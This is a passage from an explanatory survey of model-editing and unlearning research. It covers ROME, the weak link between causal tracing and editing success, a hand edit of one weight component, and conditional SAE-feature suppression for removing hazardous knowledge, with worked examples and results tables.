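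They tested the idea with a weight edit called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The second weight matrix W of a multilayer perceptron turns a list of neuron activities k into an output Wk. ROME takes k*, the average activities at the end of "Space Needle" in a set of short texts, and searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

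The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which patterns of activity are common, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on them. For any other activities k, the output changes by

s × (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

For k*, s is 1. If s is 0.05 at the end of "Golden Gate Bridge", the edit adds a twentieth of the change there. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the share of questions that GPT-2 XL answered as desired from 22.2% to 99.8%.

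### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues treated successful edits as support for their account of where the model stores facts, but they compared tracing and editing results only as averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly.

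For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that tracing restored. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring multilayer perceptrons at a time and took the highest value over all tokens. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

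If an edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If the edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should instead work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains.

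| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer of the edit | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These numbers somewhat understate tracing's value, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

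Tracing helped most when the edit closely imitated it, by forcing the model to give the right answer when noise was added to the subject. Even then, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each one. Edits to layers 4 to 9, the usual range, changed many facts that seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

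A made-up model shows how this can happen. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and layer 15 adds nothing to any city's logit. Tracing would find the fact in layer 5. Editing layer 15 to add 8 to the logit of "Paris" would still change the answer, because the residual stream sums the layers' contributions, and the 8 for "Paris" outweighs the 3 that layer 5 still adds to "Seattle".

Hase and colleagues suggest such an explanation, in which many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, citing evidence that swapping layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues find the idea more puzzling, citing evidence that arbitrary swaps do serious damage. If later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, it should matter where new information enters.

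Tracing can still help with editing despite this result. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but not where changing the weights will best alter it.

The same problem affects studies that use a successful edit as evidence of where a model encodes something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined an earlier claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model encode truthfulness. These were the heads whose activations best allowed a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each of them made the model more truthful, but doing so at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

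Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, with a strength that depends on the input. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of the 24 heads they tried individually, five were each enough on their own, although the classifier did poorly on all five.

The first comparison favoured the selected heads, probably because the fixed vectors came from the same activations as the classifier, so a head on which the classifier did badly also got a noisy vector. This result covers only one behaviour in one model, but anyone who cites an edit as evidence for a location should show that an equally well-trained edit elsewhere fails.

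Tracing and editing sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare layers, so even the higher one doesn't show that tracing a particular fact would help to edit it.

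### Rewriting one piece by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a small language model into simple pieces. Several of these pieces respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of these pieces by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

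They kept the number that the piece reads from an activation, v · x, but replaced the direction it writes, so its output is now

−α × (v · x) × d,

where d is the unit vector along the output direction for the token "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticons. With α = 3, a reading of −2 adds 6d to the residual stream. A reading of −0.1 on unrelated text adds 0.3d, and a positive reading makes "o" less likely.

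The edit made the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the edited and original models both on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon and on all tokens in the dataset where the piece has no importance. For comparison, they fine-tuned a small addition to the same weight matrix (a LoRA) to predict "o" after emoticons and leave the surrounding text unchanged.

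| Fine-tuned on | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on all other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 excerpts | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| 947 excerpts | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

Fine-tuning on ten excerpts preserved the model's behavior on the kind of text in those excerpts, but not on text in general. The hand edit did better on general text, presumably because the decomposition had already used a lot of text to find a piece that rarely matters elsewhere. With enough examples, fine-tuning was better on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the company where several of the researchers work, describes the hand edit's side effects as about as low as fine-tuning's, with a remaining gap in performance.

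Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them, so they call the example cherry-picked. They also expect better editing techniques to reduce the side effects. The one layer after the edited layer, for example, may respond to the new direction in unintended ways.

A low importance value gives only limited assurance against such side effects, because it covers only what happens when a piece is removed. The hand edit removes the old direction and adds a new, possibly much larger one, which the decomposition's training never tested.

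### Suppressing a feature wherever it fires

Developers may also want to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. They usually test it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions, and use MMLU, which covers general academic subjects, to check for side effects.

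Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, suppressed SAE features for this purpose. One feature in Gemma-2B fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. In a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, it fired mostly on the correct option, A. They set the feature to a range of values wherever it fired.

| Value given to the feature | Model's answer |
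|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Zero ablation, the usual test, had no noticeable effect on this question, but pushing the feature far below zero reversed the answer. As with the edits to facts, controlling the output didn't require the feature to have driven the original answer. The strongest values in the table are also well outside the feature's normal range, since it can't normally go below zero and its highest activation on the WMDP texts was 10.9.

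The new answer depended partly on the order of the four options. The edit made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings for this question, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' own directions mattered. They kept the features as triggers but pushed the activation along the directions of random features. This worked much less well in Gemma-2-2B, but about as well as the original method in Gemma-2B. In Gemma-2B, the selected features may have served mainly to detect the subject.

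Suppressing 10 to 20 features made Gemma-2-2B lose the ability to answer a large part of the test correctly. But the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text and is meant to preserve them on ordinary text.

### When the cost exceeds the benefit

Whether suppressing a feature is worthwhile depends on what it does on all the inputs where it is active. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and graders score each answer from 0 to 10. A feature causes a bad behaviour on 5% of the questions, and suppressing it there raises the score by 2. The feature is also active on another 20%, where it is useful and suppressing it lowers the score by 0.3.

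An always-on edit suppresses the feature wherever it is active. A conditional edit suppresses it only when a detector fires, which in this example happens in 90% of the bad cases and 5% of the useful ones.

| Questions | Number | Change per question | Total, always on | Total, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drives the bad behaviour | 500 | +2 | +1,000 | +900 |
| Feature is active and useful | 2,000 | −0.3 | −600 | −30 |
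| Feature is inactive | 7,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | | +400 | +870 |

The always-on edit raises the average score by 0.04 but makes four answers worse for every one it improves. If the loss per useful question were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, a net loss. The conditional edit would still gain 900 − 60 = 840.

Making an edit conditional isn't always better. The detector misses 50 bad cases, which loses 100 points, but it spares 1,900 useful questions from the edit. The condition is therefore better only if the edit loses more than 100/1,900, or about 0.05, points per useful question.

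How harmful the edit appears also depends on the test inputs. A developer who checked only the 500 bad cases would see a gain of 2 and no loss. On a general benchmark where the feature is active and useful on 2% of the questions, the average loss would be 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is too small to notice. A weight edit can also slightly change the answers where the feature is inactive, because the activations on different inputs overlap.

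### Adding a condition

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) make suppression depend on the whole text. They calculate the share of tokens on which any selected feature fires. If this share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, they set all the selected features to a large negative value at every token, and otherwise they change nothing.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler condition, an activation threshold slightly above zero. One version of the method suppresses the features that pass the threshold. In another, those features only trigger a change to a single different feature, labelled as related to refusal.

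Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a small classifier on SAE features to recognize the unwanted subject. When the classifier detects that subject, they replace the model's response with "I don't know", without suppressing any features.

| Method and model | Dangerous questions answered correctly | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
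| Farrell and colleagues' method, run by Muhamed and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B | 100% → 59.2% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Conditional method of Muhamed and colleagues, same model | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, selected features, Gemma-2-2B | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, refusal feature, Gemma-2-2B | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.8% → 0% | 36.0% → 35.5% |
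| Li and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B | 32.2% → 0% | 35.9% → 34.5% |

The first two rows start at 100% because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly for every ordering of the options. The last two rows use cybersecurity questions, and the others use biology questions.

The side effects in the first two rows are almost equal by design. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on general questions. There were 305 general questions, so the two methods differ by about one question. The advantage of the condition appears in the first column, where guessing would score 25%.

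Part of that advantage comes from a better choice of features, so a cleaner test keeps the features the same. When Muhamed and colleagues suppressed the features strongly in every text, accuracy on general questions fell, but it stayed above 99% when they applied the condition.

The general questions in this test were about history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Features for dangerous biology rarely fire on most of these subjects, so the test could easily miss damage to harmless biology. Muhamed and colleagues ran a harder test in which a model had to forget some BBC articles and remember others. Its score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the others fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. But the model could still reproduce much of the exact wording of the articles it was meant to forget, and its score on that task fell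 only from 21.2 to 11.8.

A conditional edit can still reduce a model's general accuracy. The stronger version of Khoriaty and colleagues' method removed almost all the dangerous knowledge but lowered accuracy on general questions by 3.6 percentage points, whereas RMU caused no loss in their test.

Li and colleagues' 0% accuracy overstates their method's advantage over the weight-editing methods they tested, which left roughly 25 to 33%, because an answer of "I don't know" always counts as wrong, while a model that has forgotten everything would still guess right about a quarter of the time. The side effects are a fairer comparison. Their method lowered accuracy on general questions by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points in the two models, while RMU lowered it by 3.8 and 2.5.

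They also prove a simple limit on the damage. If the detector never fires on a harmless input, the model's behaviour there is exactly as before, so

average damage ≤ false-alarm rate × largest possible damage.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a loss of at most 10 points per answer, the average loss can't exceed 0.1 points. The detector still needs testing on the inputs people will use. Li and colleagues traced several false alarms to features that respond to a style of answering, including one that fires on openings such as "The correct answer is". That phrasing was common in their cybersecurity training examples, so the detector had partly learned the style instead of the subject.

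A better detector can't help when the model uses the same feature for two purposes on a single input. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes this problem in image generators, where SAEs often use the same features for related concepts. Suppressing the features for one concept can then damage another that the developer wants to keep. The paper proposes training the SAE so that different concepts activate different features.

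All the conditional methods in the table leave the knowledge in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the extra step. *CRISP* (2025) therefore trains the weights to suppress the selected features in texts about the unwanted subject and to preserve the original activations in harmless texts.
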